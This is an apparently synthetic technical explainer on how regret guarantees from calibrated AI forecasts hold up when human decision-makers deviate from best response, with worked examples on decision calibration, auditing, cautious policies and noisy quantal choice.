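# Calibrated AI forecasts and people who do not best-respond: how far the regret guarantees hold

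## Calibration, best response and regret

Many AI systems advise people by giving them a probability, such as the chance that a skin lesion is malignant, that a borrower will default or that a machine part will fail this week. Such a system is calibrated if the events to which it assigns a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A central result in work spanning forecasting, game theory and machine learning is that a person who acts on calibrated forecasts will have little regret, meaning that no simple change of policy would have earned them much more. Researchers have since used this result to design protocols for human-AI decisions, including some in which the person and the AI exchange opinions over several rounds. Nearly all the proofs assume that the person takes the action that would be optimal if the forecast were true. People often do something else, and how much of the guarantee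 still holds then depends on where the assumption enters the proof.

### One decision, ten rounds

Suppose a person must repeatedly decide whether to act. Let $y$ be 1 if some event occurs and 0 if it does not. Acting gives a utility of $y - t$, where the threshold $t$ lies between 0 and 1, and not acting gives 0. For instance, a technician who replaces a part early gains 1 if the part was about to fail and loses $t$ either way. Before the person chooses, an AI advisor gives a forecast $p$, the probability it assigns to the event. The best response is the action with the highest expected utility if the forecast is correct. In that case, acting has an expected utility of $p - t$, so the best response is to act when $p$ is at least $t$.

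Let $t$ be 0.4, and suppose that in ten rounds the advisor gives a forecast of 0.2 five times and 0.6 five times. Calibration requires that among all occasions with forecast $p$ the event occurs a fraction $p$ of the time, so here it must occur once in the first five rounds and three times in the other five. Calibration error measures the departure from this. For each forecast value, take the number of rounds $n_p$ with that forecast and the number of events $m_p$ among them, and add up the gaps:

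$$\mathrm{Cal} = \sum_p |p\,n_p - m_p|$$

This is a total over the whole log. Dividing it by the number of rounds $T$ gives the expected calibration error (ECE) common in machine learning.

Regret compares what the person earned with what they would have earned under another policy on the same outcomes. External regret is how much more they would have earned by always playing the best single action. Swap regret is how much more they would have earned by applying the best fixed rule for replacing their actions, such as "act wherever I held back, and hold back wherever I acted". Such a rule can replace every action with the same one, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret. The table shows three possible sets of outcomes for the ten forecasts, assuming the person always best-responds.

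| Events at forecast 0.2 | Events at forecast 0.6 | Calibration error | Payoff | External regret | Swap regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

With the outcomes in the middle row, the person is wrong in both directions. No single action would have earned more than 0, but reversing every choice would have earned 1. In the bottom row, a large calibration error does not lower the person's payoff, because each frequency lies on the same side of the threshold as its forecast.

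### Why it pays to act on calibrated forecasts

Calibration means that the event occurred in 60% of the rounds where the forecast was 0.6, so in those rounds acting had an average payoff of $0.6 - t$ and not acting had a payoff of 0. A policy based only on the forecast must treat these rounds alike, so its average payoff can be at most the larger of the two. Best response achieves that maximum, both here and at every other forecast value. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the general theorem that with perfectly calibrated forecasts, no map from forecasts to actions has a higher expected payoff than best response, whatever the actions and payoffs. Conversely, if best response is the optimal map in every decision problem, the forecasts must be calibrated. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, trace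 the link between calibration and swap regret to a 1997 paper by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra.

The theorem compares only policies that use the forecast alone. An advisor that gives 0.4 in all ten rounds of the table's top row is also calibrated, since four events occurred, but best response to it earns 0 instead of 1. The theorem also doesn't cover a person who knows something the advisor does not. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a telehealth doctor who has information about the patient that the model lacks. The model's probability can be calibrated on the model's inputs and still be the wrong number for this doctor to act on.

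*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample showing that high accuracy does not make up for poor calibration. It is adapted here to the act-or-not decision. In 100 rounds with 50 events, an advisor forecasts only 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time, both when the event occurs and when it does not. Its Brier score, the sum of squared gaps between forecast and outcome, is 20, which is better than the 25 of a constant forecast of 0.5. A person with $t = 0.1$ who acts in the 50 rounds with forecast 1 meets 40 events and earns 35, but would have earned 40 by acting in every round.

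Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so the useful guarantee is one that degrades gradually. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any sequence of forecasts and binary outcomes, and any best-responding person with payoffs between −1 and 1,

$$\text{external regret} \le 4\,\mathrm{Cal}.$$

The proof first builds a scoring rule from the person's payoffs. A best responder's action depends only on the forecast, so their payoff depends only on the forecast and the outcome. The scoring rule uses the negative of that payoff as a penalty. If the event has probability $q$, a forecast of $q$ minimizes the expected penalty, because the person responds with the best action for $q$.

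The lowest achievable penalty, plotted against the true frequency $q$, is a concave curve whose slope never exceeds 2 in size, because payoffs stay between −1 and 1. If a person best-responds to forecast $p$ when the frequency is $q$, their expected penalty is the height at $q$ of the tangent drawn at $p$. Between $p$ and $q$, the tangent and the curve each change by at most $2|p-q|$, so the person's penalty exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most $4|p-q|$ per round. Summed over all rounds, this excess is at most four times the calibration error.

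The benchmark in the argument is the best action in each forecast group, which is harder to match than any single fixed action. The same bound therefore holds for swap regret, and Roth and Shi state it in that form. The factor 4 is a worst case. Gopalan and Hu give 2 for payoffs between 0 and 1. For the act-or-not decision the factor is 1, because when the forecast is $p$ and the frequency is $q$, the person loses $|q-t|$ per round if $t$ lies between $p$ and $q$, and nothing otherwise. In the table's middle row, the person loses 0.2 per round, or 2 in total, compared with a calibration error of 4.

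### From full calibration to decision calibration

Full calibration is hard to guarantee. The forecasts must hold up against any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses after seeing the earlier forecasts, and an algorithm is judged by how fast its total error grows with the number of rounds $T$. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) explains the classical rate of $T^{2/3}$. The algorithm picks its forecasts from a grid of $m$ values. Controlling the error at all $m$ values at once contributes about $\sqrt{mT}$ to the bound and rounding to the grid contributes about $T/m$, so the best choice is $m \approx T^{1/3}$, which gives an error of order $T^{2/3}$. Dagan and colleagues improved slightly on this rate in 2025, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) obtains an exponent of about 0.6629.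 No algorithm can guarantee an exponent below 0.54389, according to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), and the best achievable exponent is still unknown. A person who knew their own payoffs and ran a learning algorithm on the outcomes could do without the advisor and keep their swap regret to order $\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, $T^{2/3}$ is 464, $T^{0.6629}$ is 448 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 100.

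With more than two possible outcomes, the known rates are much worse. For forecasts with $d$ components, Roth and Shi put the best known rate at $T^{2d/(2d+1)}$, while Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, put it at $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$. The difference hardly matters here, because at $d = 10$ the exponents are 0.95 and 0.92, and with either one the error per round is still around one half after 10,000 rounds. Collecting data in advance does not remove the problem, since full calibration takes a number of samples exponential in the number of classes (Zhao and colleagues, 2021, cited by Hullman and colleagues).

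Kleinberg and colleagues propose a weaker requirement than full calibration. They define the U-calibration error of a log as the largest external regret that any best responder with bounded payoffs would have had on it. By the bound above, full calibration is enough to keep this error small, but it is not necessary. With the outcomes in the table's bottom row, no threshold $t$ produces positive external regret, even though the calibration error is 3. Their forecasting algorithm keeps U-calibration error to order $\sqrt{T}$. They also prove that for binary events, a family of two-action threshold decisions determines the worst case up to a constant factor. This family is equivalent to the running example's act-or-not decision at every possible $t$.

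As the middle row of the table showed, external regret is a lenient standard. Decision calibration is enough to meet the stricter standard of swap regret. Forecasts are decision-calibrated for a person if they are unbiased on average across the rounds that share the same best response. The act-or-not decision has two such groups, the rounds with $p \ge t$ and the rest, and in each the average forecast must equal the frequency of the event. Within a group, the average payoff from each action depends only on the average outcome. In the rounds where the person acted, acting therefore gave the average payoff that the forecasts implied, and they implied that acting was better than not acting. Roth and Shi, who build on work by Noarov and colleagues (2023), bound total swap regret by $2L$ times the sum of the groups' total biases, where $L$ measures how strongly payoffs respond to the outcome.

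The advisor does not need to know $t$ for this. With a binary event, the forecasts that share a best response always form an interval, whatever the payoffs, so an algorithm that stays unbiased on every interval of a fine grid works for every best responder. There are about $T$ such intervals, and the achievable bias grows only with the logarithm of their number. Roth and Shi use this to get swap regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, for every best responder with a fixed number of actions. In higher dimensions, their main regret bound was of order $T^{2/3}$ and held only for people whose choices vary smoothly with the forecast. Rivkin and colleagues now get $d\sqrt{kT}$ for exact best responders with at most $k$ actions, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the payoffs. Their advisor must know $k$, and the algorithm is slow to run.

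Decision calibration gives a weaker guarantee than full calibration. In a contrived example, an advisor forecasts 0.5 five times and the event occurs every time, then forecasts 0.7 five times and the event occurs once. A person with $t = 0.4$ acts on both forecasts, and the average forecast and the event's frequency are both 0.6. The forecasts are therefore decision-calibrated for this person, who earns 2 and has no swap regret, but would have earned 3 by not acting at 0.7. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) draws this distinction in general. Swap regret considers replacing one action with another every time it is taken, while a stronger notion of regret lets the replacement depend on the forecast. Full calibration controls the stronger notion, but decision calibration does not. Decision calibration for one decision also doesn't limit swap regret in another. With the same forecasts and outcomes,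 a person with $t = 0.6$ acts only at 0.7, earns −2 and has a swap regret of 4.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor who has the advisor's log of forecasts and outcomes and knows $t$ can simply split the rounds at $t$ and compare the average forecast with the frequency of the event on each side. With 400 independent rounds on a side, the standard error of that frequency is at most 0.025. The auditor can also use the log to compute the regret that a best responder would have had under any other payoffs. Kleinberg and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the worst-case external regret over all bounded payoffs.

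Certifying low swap regret for every possible decision is harder. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each outcome $y$ is 1 with exactly the forecast probability and 0 otherwise, so calibration is perfect, but practically no forecast occurs twice in a finite log. Suppose the person names a number $a$ and receives $1-(a-y)^2$, so that the best response is to name the forecast. In hindsight, a swap rule can replace every number with the outcome that followed it, so the measured swap regret is at least 1/9 per round however long the log is. Therefore no measure can both bound the swap regret of every exact best responder and approach zero on long samples from a calibrated advisor.

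The usual remedy is to round the forecasts into about $T^{1/3}$ bins before measuring calibration error. The error measured on a calibrated advisor then shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, but the guarantee covers a person who rounds the forecast the same way and best-responds to the rounded number. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a measure with a better error rate, but it also requires the person to respond in a prescribed way.

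An auditor cannot use a log of only forecasts and outcomes to check the proof's assumption that the person best-responds, because the log does not record actions. The proof of the bound of four times the calibration error first replaces the person's payoff with a function of forecast and outcome alone. This is valid only because, in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the agent "trusts the Forecaster" and takes the optimal action for the forecast. The argument for decision calibration makes the same assumption when it treats the rounds with $p \ge t$ as the rounds in which the person acted. In the table's top row, where the calibration error is 0, someone with the same threshold of 0.4 could instead act at 0.2 and hold back at 0.6. This person would earn −1 and have a swap regret of 2, but the auditor's log would be identical to that of the best responder who earned 1. To tell the two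 apart, the auditor needs a record of the actions. If the interface transforms the forecast, the auditor also needs the probability that was displayed to the person.

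## What a regret bound becomes when the person deviates

Suppose the auditor has a record of the person's actions, and some of them are not best responses. If the advisor is fully calibrated, the regret bounds still hold with one extra term, the response loss, which is the average expected utility the person loses by not best-responding to the forecast. If the advisor is only decision-calibrated, the bounds can fail even with this term, because the definition of decision calibration assumes that the person best-responds.

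### Adding the response loss to the bound

Let $u(a,q)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ when the event has probability $q$. In the act-or-not decision, this is $q-t$ for acting and 0 for not acting. Let $b(p)$ be the best response to forecast $p$ and $r(p)$ the action the person takes. Let $w_p$ be the fraction of rounds with forecast $p$, and $q_p$ the frequency of the event in those rounds. Full calibration means $q_p = p$, so the person's average payoff is

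$$\sum_p w_p\,u(r(p),q_p) = \sum_p w_p\,u(r(p),p).$$

The right-hand side contains no outcomes, so anyone who knows the person's rule can work out from the forecasts alone what the person will earn, even if the rule is poor. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, prove that forecasts are fully calibrated if and only if the predicted loss equals the real loss for every loss function and decision rule.

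The response loss is the gap between two such predicted payoffs:

$$R = \sum_p w_p\,\big[u(b(p),p) - u(r(p),p)\big].$$

It limits swap regret for a simple reason. A swap rule replaces $r(p)$ with some other action. If the frequency is exactly $p$, no replacement can earn more than $b(p)$ would, so the gain in that group of rounds is at most the group's share of $R$. If the frequency is $q_p$ instead, the gain changes by at most $c\,|q_p-p|$, where $c$ is the largest difference between two actions in how strongly their payoffs depend on the outcome. Adding up the groups gives

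$$\text{swap regret per round} \le R + c\,\frac{\mathrm{Cal}}{T}.$$

The factor $c$ is 1 for the act-or-not decision and at most 4 for payoffs between −1 and 1, as in the bound for best responders.

For external regret, the usefulness of the forecasts also matters. Let $V$ be the value of the forecasts over the best fixed action, that is, what a best responder is predicted to earn minus what the best single action is predicted to earn. Then

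$$\text{external regret per round} \le R - V + c\,\frac{\mathrm{Cal}}{T},$$

and under full calibration external regret is exactly $R - V$. A person can therefore waste an amount up to $V$ without having any positive external regret.

Both results require the person's rule to depend only on the forecast. Suppose an advisor forecasts 0.6 in ten rounds, the event occurs in six of them, and a person with $t = 0.4$ acts in five. If the person chooses those five rounds independently of the outcomes, as with purely random errors, the person earns 1 on average. The person earns −1 if the five rounds include all four without the event, and 3 if the event occurs in all five. Calibration does not limit how strongly the person's choices can be correlated with the outcomes. Zhao and colleagues exclude rules that depend on more than the forecast from their definitions, and point to multicalibration, which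 requires calibration within many subgroups of cases, as the tool for studying them.

### A person who waits for 0.97

Suppose the threshold is 0.9, as it might be for an expensive machine part, but the person acts only when the forecast is at least 0.97. Someone who treats high probabilities as lower than stated could behave this way. The table gives average payoffs per round for three fully calibrated advisors.

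| Forecasts | Best responder earns | Person earns | Response loss $R$ | Value of forecasts $V$ | External regret | Swap regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.00255 | 0.00245 | 0.005 | −0.00255 | 0 |
| Half at 0.2, half at 0.95 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| All at 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With uniform forecasts, the best responder acts in a tenth of the rounds and gains 0.05 on average in each, or 0.005 per round over all rounds. The person misses the rounds with forecasts between 0.9 and 0.97. These are 7% of all rounds, and acting in them would have gained 0.035 on average, so the response loss is 0.00245, or 49% of the best responder's gain. Yet external regret is negative, because the best fixed action is never to act, and the person did better than that. Swap regret is zero because a swap rule has to treat all the rounds in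 which the person held back alike. The average forecast in those rounds is 0.485, so acting in all of them would have lost 0.415 on average in each.

In the middle row, the person never acts and loses the entire value of the forecasts, but both regrets are zero. If the advisor forecasts only 0.2 and 0.95, this person's regret is positive only when more than 93% of the forecasts are 0.95.

When every forecast is 0.95, the person loses 0.05 per round, which comes to 500 after 10,000 rounds and 5,000 after 100,000. A better forecasting algorithm cannot reduce this loss, since the calibration error is already zero. For this person, a guarantee that regret grows only like $\sqrt{T}$ therefore becomes a guarantee of $\sqrt{T}$ plus $0.05\,T$.

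The same mistake therefore causes very different losses depending on where the forecasts fall. The response loss is at most the distance between the person's threshold and the correct one, times the share of forecasts that fall between them. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) compare two rain forecasters in a place where it rains half the time. One always gives 50% and is perfectly calibrated. The other nearly always gives 0% or 100%, correctly, but on about 1% of days it gives 49% when the true rate is 51%, or the reverse. They show that the miscalibrated forecaster is at least as good as the calibrated one for every best responder. With $t = 0.9$, a person who waits for 0.97 earns 0.0495 per round using the miscalibrated forecaster, the same as the best responder, because none of its forecasts lie between 0.9 and 0.97.

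A stricter benchmark would show the loss in the first two rows. *Proper Calibeating* uses a stronger regret that compares the person with every map from forecasts to actions. Under full calibration, this regret equals $R$. U-calibration and the related calibration decision loss cannot replace it because both, as Feng and colleagues describe them, measure the payoff lost by someone who "naively" best-responds.

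### Why decision calibration is more fragile

The derivation above used $q_p = p$ at every forecast value. Decision calibration requires only that forecasts are right on average within the groups defined by the best response. If the person follows a different rule, their actions don't match these groups, and the errors inside a group no longer cancel.

Suppose the threshold for acting is 0.5 and the advisor forecasts 0.6 and 0.8 equally often. The event occurs in 80% of the rounds with forecast 0.6 and in 60% of those with forecast 0.8. A best responder acts on both forecasts. The forecasts average 0.7 and the event occurs in 70% of all rounds, so the forecasts are decision-calibrated, and the best responder earns the predicted 0.2 per round.

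Now suppose a person acts only when the forecast is at least 0.7 and therefore skips half of all rounds. According to the forecasts, each skipped round was worth 0.1, so the predicted response loss is 0.05. In fact the event occurs in 80% of the skipped rounds, so they were worth 0.3 each and the real loss is 0.15. The person earns 0.05 instead of the predicted 0.15. Swap regret equals the real loss of 0.15, which is three times the predicted response loss, even though the decision calibration error is zero.

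The difference between the real and the predicted loss is the share of skipped rounds times the forecast's bias in them, here 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The bias can also help the person. If the frequencies were 0.45 at forecast 0.6 and 0.95 at forecast 0.8, the forecasts would still be decision-calibrated, but a person who acts only on forecasts of at least 0.7 would earn 0.225, more than the best responder's 0.2. Decision calibration at 0.5 therefore doesn't determine whether a person who deviates loses more than predicted, loses less, or even gains.

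The standard proof assumes the best response in two places. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, prove that if forecasts are decision-calibrated up to an error $\varepsilon$, a best responder with $|A|$ actions has swap regret of at most $2L|A|\varepsilon$ per round, where $L$ measures how strongly payoffs depend on the outcome. They start with the payoff the person would have received after swapping actions and replace the outcomes with the forecasts, which changes the payoff by at most $L|A|\varepsilon$. They then undo the swap, which cannot lower the predicted payoff because the original actions were best responses. Finally, they put the real outcomes back, which again changes the payoff by at most $L|A|\varepsilon$.

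If the person deviates, undoing the swap can lower the predicted payoff by up to $R$, so this explicit use of the best-response assumption adds $R$ to the bound. The proof also uses the assumption implicitly when it exchanges forecasts and outcomes. These exchanges are valid only if the forecasts are unbiased within each group when cases are grouped by the action the person actually took. In the example, the forecasts in these groups are biased by 0.2 in opposite directions.

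*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) describes a similar failure that involves no human error. A learner with a limited budget faces an opponent who mixes two moves equally. Each forecast predicts one of the two moves with certainty, and the learner's best response to either forecast is the same action, with utility 1/2. A correct forecast of the even mixture would have led the learner to a different action, with utility 3/5 at the same cost. Because both wrong forecasts lead to the same action, their errors cancel in the group average, and the learner loses 1/10 per round even though the measured error is zero. This cannot happen without a budget, since an action that is optimal against each of two moves is also optimal against any mixture of them. The paper fixes the problem by splitting the groups further, according to whether the budget constrains the learner.

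### Calibrating for the rule the person uses

The same remedy, making the forecasts unbiased within the groups formed by the person's own actions, works for people who deviate. Zhao and colleagues' original definition allows for this because it takes a set of loss functions and a set of decision rules, which need not be best responses. For every pair of loss function and decision rule, the loss predicted from the forecasts must equal the real loss. If the set of rules contains both the person's rule and the best response, the real response loss equals the predicted one.

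Swap regret is possible even when predicted and real losses are equal. Suppose the threshold for acting is 0.5, an advisor always forecasts 0.2, and the event occurs in 90% of rounds. A best responder never acts, so the predicted and real payoffs are both 0, but always acting would have earned 0.4. Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, explain that a bound on swap regret needs the version of this condition first used by Noarov and colleagues in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023). That version requires the predictions to be right for every action the person could have taken in a group, including those they did not take. For the act-or-not decision, this means comparing forecasts with outcomes in both groups, as in the definition used so far.

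Tang and colleagues use "type regret" to mean how much more a person would have earned by best-responding as if they had someone else's utility, and they credit the guarantee that bounds it to Zhao and colleagues. If the forecasts are decision-calibrated for a set of utilities, a person who follows the best-response rule for any utility in the set earns what the forecasts predict. The best response to the person's own utility has the highest predicted payoff, so it also has the highest real payoff among these rules. With a calibration error of $\varepsilon$, type regret is at most $2L|A|\varepsilon$. Tang and colleagues prove the same bound for a person who first imitates another type and then swaps the resulting actions.

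This covers people who shift their threshold. A person with $t = 0.9$ who acts only when the forecast is at least 0.97 takes the same actions as a best responder with $t = 0.97$. If the forecasts are decision-calibrated for both thresholds, the person cannot lose by going back to 0.9 and would gain the response loss that the forecasts predict. If they stay at 0.97, their swap regret is at most $R + 2L|A|\varepsilon$.

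In the example with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8, the advisor would have to be calibrated for the thresholds 0.5 and 0.7. The recalibration algorithm of Zhao and colleagues searches for the partition of the forecasts with the largest average errors, adds each part's average error to the forecasts in it, and repeats until no partition has a large error. Here the worst partition splits the forecasts at 0.7, so the algorithm raises 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers 0.8 to 0.6. The person who acts only on forecasts of at least 0.7 then acts in the better half of the rounds and earns 0.15 instead of 0.05. The best responder still earns 0.2. The correction therefore removes the unpredicted part of the loss, 0.10, and leaves the predicted response loss of 0.05.

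With a binary event, it is easy to cover many possible thresholds. The algorithm of Roth and Shi already keeps forecasts unbiased on every interval of a fine grid, and a person with any threshold, right or wrong, acts when the forecast falls in an interval. If a more erratic person acts on forecasts between 0.5 and 0.6 and on those above 0.9, the total bias over those rounds is at most the sum of the biases on the two intervals. More generally, the number of groups in the method of Noarov and colleagues grows only in proportion to the number of utilities and actions it covers. Covering 100 candidate thresholds for the act-or-not decision takes 200 groups.

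With more than two outcomes, some simple rules are not best responses to any utility. Suppose a doctor sees probabilities for seven skin conditions and treats the patient whenever the largest exceeds 80%. The doctor treats when either of two conditions has probability 100%, but not when each has probability 50%. No best responder does this, because an action that is best at two forecasts is also best at every mixture of them. Calibration for all two-action best responders therefore does not cover this doctor, but calibration for all eight-action best responders does. Such a responder can take a different action for each condition whose probability exceeds 80% and an eighth action otherwise, and the doctor's treatment group is the union of the first seven cases.

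Zhao and colleagues show that their algorithm can calibrate forecasts for all decisions with at most $K$ actions using a number of samples polynomial in $K$, the number of outcome classes and the inverse of the tolerated error. The hard step is finding the worst partition. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that this kind of decision calibration is computationally inefficient. In practice, Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp partitions with smooth ones and search by gradient descent.

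They tested the method on images of skin lesions in seven categories, using a classifier with about 90% accuracy, 500 randomly drawn loss functions and three actions. In an example with a medically motivated loss function, the hospital's real loss was generally much greater than predicted before recalibration, but the two were nearly equal afterwards. Across the random loss functions, recalibration also narrowed the gap between predicted and real losses within about five steps, but the real losses improved only slightly. The decision-makers were simulated best responders, so the experiment shows how well the method corrects predicted losses, but not what a doctor with a shifted threshold would gain.

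*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) considers a person who applies a function to the forecast before best-responding. For example, someone who starts to act at a forecast of 0.97, when the best response is to start at 0.9, is best-responding to the forecast minus 0.07. The paper measures how much a best responder could gain by applying functions from a chosen class. If every function is allowed, this gain is quadratically related to the expected calibration error. For a restricted class, the difficulty of the problem depends on the complexity of the sets where its functions exceed a cutoff. The problem is therefore simpler for an advisor that has to cover only increasing functions than for one that has to cover all functions.

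Another repair changes the displayed forecast. Zhao and colleagues show that for any one decision with $K$ actions, a decision-calibrated advisor's forecasts can be merged into at most $K$ displayed probabilities that are fully calibrated and leave every best response unchanged. Each displayed probability is the average of the forecasts that share a best response. With uniform forecasts and $t = 0.9$, the interface would show 0.45 or 0.95. The best responder still earns 0.005. The person who waits for 0.97 now never acts, so their response loss rises from 0.00245 to 0.005. A person who waits only for 0.93 would act every time the interface shows 0.95, so their response loss falls from 0.00045 to zero. Whether merging helps therefore depends on the size of the person's error.

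### When it is still optimal to trust the forecasts

A person who knows that the forecasts are only partially calibrated might reasonably doubt whether to best-respond. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) studies what a cautious person should do when they know which calibration conditions the forecasts satisfy but not the true frequencies. A policy's guaranteed payoff is its lowest expected payoff under any frequencies consistent with those conditions, and the cautious person picks the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff.

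If the calibration conditions include decision calibration for the person's own decision, the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff is the best response. A best responder earns the predicted payoff under all frequencies consistent with the conditions, because the errors cancel within each group. No other policy has a higher guaranteed payoff, because every forecast might be exactly right, and then no other policy earns more than the best response. Further calibration conditions do not change this, and one advisor can meet the requirement for several decisions at once.

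In the example with threshold 0.5 and forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8, the best responder is guaranteed 0.2. A person who acts only on forecasts of 0.7 or higher can earn anything from −0.05 to 0.25. The worst consistent case is a frequency of 0.4 at forecast 0.8 and 1 at forecast 0.6, and the most favourable case reverses the two frequencies. Waiting for a higher forecast therefore makes the payoff uncertain here, even though it may feel like the careful choice.

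The theorem assumes that the person knows only that the forecasts are calibrated, and it shows only that no other policy based on them has a better worst case. Someone who has recorded the event in 45% of the rounds with forecast 0.6 should stop acting on that forecast. The result weakens gradually as calibration gets worse. If the total bias in each group, averaged over all rounds, is at most $\varepsilon$, best response is within $mL\varepsilon$ of the highest guaranteed payoff, where $m$ is the number of actions. For the act-or-not decision, this bound is $2\varepsilon$.

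Without decision calibration, the cautious person's optimal action is the best response to the most damaging probability consistent with the known conditions, rather than to the forecast itself. Finding it means solving an optimization problem on past data and then a smaller one for each new forecast. The easiest case is calibration within fixed bins, where the person should respond to the average forecast in the bin. Suppose forecasts are uniform and calibrated only within four equal bins, and the threshold is 0.9. The top bin runs from 0.75 to 1 and has an average of 0.875, so the cautious person should not act even on a forecast of 0.99. An ordinary best responder would act on any forecast of 0.9 or higher. In the worst case, the event would occur in only about 69% of the rounds where they acted, and they would lose about 0.021 per round, averaged over all rounds. But if the forecasts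 were fully calibrated, the cautious person would give up their entire value of 0.005 per round.

Kiyani and colleagues tested a cautious rule on two datasets with neural networks trained to minimize squared error, which ensures only that the forecast errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts. In the bike-sharing task, where the decision was how much capacity to provide, best response earned 0.474 on ordinary test data and the cautious rule earned 0.463. Under the distribution most harmful to best response among those consistent with this lack of correlation, best response earned 0.393 and the cautious rule 0.412. In a housing investment task, best response earned 0.216 and the cautious rule 0.207 on ordinary data, against 0.155 and 0.166 under the harmful distribution. The researchers computed the harmful distributions, so the results show how much caution loses on ordinary data and gains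 under those distributions, but not how often it would do better.

In these experiments a program worked out the cautious rule. A person would have to do the same calculation, or have the interface do it, and then follow an answer that can contradict the number on the screen. Decision calibration removes the need for this calculation, but the person still has to know their own payoffs and best-respond to the forecast exactly. The theory also assumes a finite set of actions and payoffs that are linear in the outcome. This excludes people such as a risk-averse investor who forecasts a return and cares about more than its average. Lu and colleagues extend swap regret guarantees to such people by having the advisor forecast additional functions of the outcome. In general, the resources their method needs grow exponentially with the number of outcome dimensions, and their guarantees also assume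 that people best-respond.

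## People who choose noisily

People make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal than when one is clearly better. Quantal response is a model of choice with this property, and it is the main form of bounded rationality that theorems about calibrated forecasts allow for. The person chooses at random but picks better actions more often. Given forecast $p$, they take action $a$ with probability

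$$q_a(p) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a,p)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda u(a',p)}}.$$

The precision parameter $\lambda$ controls the noise. At $\lambda = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the person comes closer to best-responding. Roth and Shi trace the model to economists including Daniel McFadden, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey. One way to derive it is to assume the person adds an independent random error to each action's utility and then picks the action that looks best. In the act-or-not decision, the person acts with probability $1/(1+e^{-\lambda(p-t)})$, which is one half when the forecast $p$ equals the threshold $t$.

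### What the noise costs

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, bound the response loss with a short calculation. Let $Z$ be the denominator of the formula above. Taking logarithms gives $u(a,p) = (\ln q_a + \ln Z)/\lambda$. Averaged over the person's random choice, this becomes $(\ln Z - H)/\lambda$, where $H = -\sum_a q_a \ln q_a$ is the entropy of the choice. The best action's utility is at most $\ln Z/\lambda$, because $Z$ already contains that action's term. The person therefore loses at most $H/\lambda$, and the entropy of a choice among $|A|$ actions is at most $\ln |A|$, so

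$$R \le \frac{\ln |A|}{\lambda}.$$

The general bound gives $0.69/\lambda$ for two actions, but the worst case is smaller. If the actions differ in expected utility by $x$, the person picks the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^{\lambda x})$ and loses $x/(1+e^{\lambda x})$ on average. This average loss peaks at about $0.28/\lambda$, when $\lambda x \approx 1.28$. A smaller gap makes mistakes more frequent but reduces the loss from each one, and a larger gap does the opposite. With ten actions, the worst case is nine equally bad alternatives to the best one, which gives an average loss of $1.10/\lambda$, compared with a general bound of $2.30/\lambda$.

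The ten-round example from the start is convenient here because both calibrated forecasts, 0.2 and 0.6, are 0.2 from the threshold $t = 0.4$. A best responder earns 0.1 per round.

| Precision $\lambda$ | Chance of the worse action | Response loss per round | Expected payoff per round | Two-action bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 27% | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
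| 10 | 12% | 0.024 | 0.076 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 1.8% | 0.004 | 0.096 | 0.014 |

At $\lambda = 10$, the person loses about a quarter of the forecasts' value, but no swap rule would improve their expected payoff, because they still act mostly in the rounds where acting is the better choice.

The bound assumes that every forecast falls at the worst distance from the threshold. If forecasts are spread evenly on both sides of the threshold, only those within roughly $1/\lambda$ of it cause much loss, and each causes a loss of at most about $1/\lambda$. The average loss is then about $1.64/\lambda^2$, or 0.016 at $\lambda = 10$, if the threshold is near the middle of the range.

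### Why a small forecast error matters less

Noise has a compensating benefit because it smooths the jump in a best responder's action at the threshold. Without noise, a tiny difference between two people can decide whether following the forecasts leaves them with swap regret. Roth and Shi prove this with an example, adapted here to the act-or-not decision. An advisor alternates between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. The event occurs every time the forecast is 0.49 and never when it is 0.51. A person with $t = 0.49$ acts in every round. The average forecast and the event's frequency are both 0.5, so the forecasts are decision-calibrated for this person, who has no swap regret. A person with $t = 0.5$ acts only at 0.51 and is wrong in every round. Their swap regret is 0.5 per round, although their utilities differ from the first person's by only 0.01.

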